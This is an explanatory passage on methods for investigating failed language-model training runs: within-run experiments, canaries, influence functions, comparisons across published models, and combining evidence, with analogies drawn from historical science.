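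In another study, Lesci and colleagues examined how giving a piece of a word its own token changes a model's behavior. Developers give tokens to the most frequent pieces, and frequent pieces aren't comparable to rare ones. But if the vocabulary has room for 50,000 pieces, those ranked 49,990th and 50,010th are almost equally frequent, and only the first gets a token. Comparing pieces just above and just below the cutoff is therefore close to a randomized experiment.

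Researchers who control the run can explain it better if they build experiments into it in advance. Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk's "Train once, answer all", presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, puts many such experiments into one pretraining run. Privacy researchers do something similar with *canaries*, test items that they randomly include in the training data or leave out. If a model has memorized none of 1,000 canaries, someone guessing which ones it trained on should get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of about 16. A score of 600 would be strong evidence of memorization.

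The typical weakness of these designs is *interference*. All the documents change the same parameters, so training on one can affect how the model handles another. In the example above, if training on the first group also lowered the loss on the second by 0.05, the true effect would be 0.18 instead of 0.13. König and colleagues say that researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Canaries can also change the model they are used to measure. They lowered accuracy by up to 5 percent in one study, but had a negligible effect in another, which used random noise.

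Comparisons within a run help explain what a model learned, on average, from particular texts, but they reveal little about a divergence caused by the learning rate, because every document in the run had the same learning-rate schedule.

*Influence functions* are meant to estimate the effect of a single document by calculating what would happen if it counted slightly less. They work well for simple statistical models, but their assumptions fail for frontier models, according to König and colleagues.

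### Comparisons across published models

Researchers can also compare large models that different developers have already trained. This costs almost nothing and provides evidence at the right scale. Its main weakness is *confounding*, which occurs when something else affects both the suspected cause and the outcome.

König and colleagues' main example is the date of release. Newer models need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. This might be due to better architectures, but developers have also chosen training data that increasingly resembles the benchmark tasks. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to separate these effects by fine-tuning published models on task-relevant data. This helps, but the comparison then measures how well a model adapts to a task as well as what it learned in pretraining.

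There are also few large models to compare, and many details of their recipes are secret. A data mixture alone can have thousands of proportions, far more than there are well-documented runs. Pooling model families increases the sample, but averaging over them may hide that a change helps one family and hurts another.

The sample is probably even worse for failed runs, because developers have little reason to publish models that diverged. If most published models used qk-layernorm, that could mean the technique prevents failures, or just that developers copy one another.

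### Combining several kinds of evidence

Currie argues in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* that historical scientists succeed by being *methodological omnivores*, who use whatever methods suit the problem and let different kinds of evidence support one another. Investigators of a failed run can also combine small reproductions, logs, new runs branched from saved checkpoints, and comparisons with other models. For example, they can use a small run to test whether a suspected cause can produce the failure, then check the log to see whether that cause was present in the failed run.

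How well this works depends on the case. Currie is confident that Polynesian settlers were mainly responsible for the extinction of the moa, the giant birds of New Zealand, because the extinction was recent, the islands were isolated, and traces of the settlers' arrival are easy to find. He thinks humans were probably not the only cause of the extinctions of large animals elsewhere tens of thousands of years ago, because the climate was also changing and, in North America, other species were spreading. Explanations of training failures may follow the same pattern. Growing logits can be a good explanation for one well-recorded run without being the general reason that large runs fail, as the different problem in Motif 3 suggests.

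In a review of *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, Miyake objects that Currie shows how many kinds of evidence historical scientists have, but says little about how strong it is. The strength of evidence greatly affects what an engineer can conclude about a failed run. Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that growing logits caused the failure, and then finds three independent pieces of evidence. If each is three times as likely when logits were the cause as when they weren't, the probability rises to 87 percent. If each is only 1.1 times as likely, it rises to 25 percent. If the three stronger pieces all rely on the same faulty log, they count as only one, and the probability should be 43 percent.

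Miyake also worries that scientists may spend decades building on a false hypothesis. Currie thinks bold speculation is worth the risk when evidence is scarce, because it can lead to new tests. A developer who attributes every divergence to attention logits might keep improving remedies for them and never record the quantity that actually caused the failures. Developers can guard against this by using the explanation to predict which new runs will fail, as Wortsman and colleagues did, and by including some runs that should train normally if the explanation is right.
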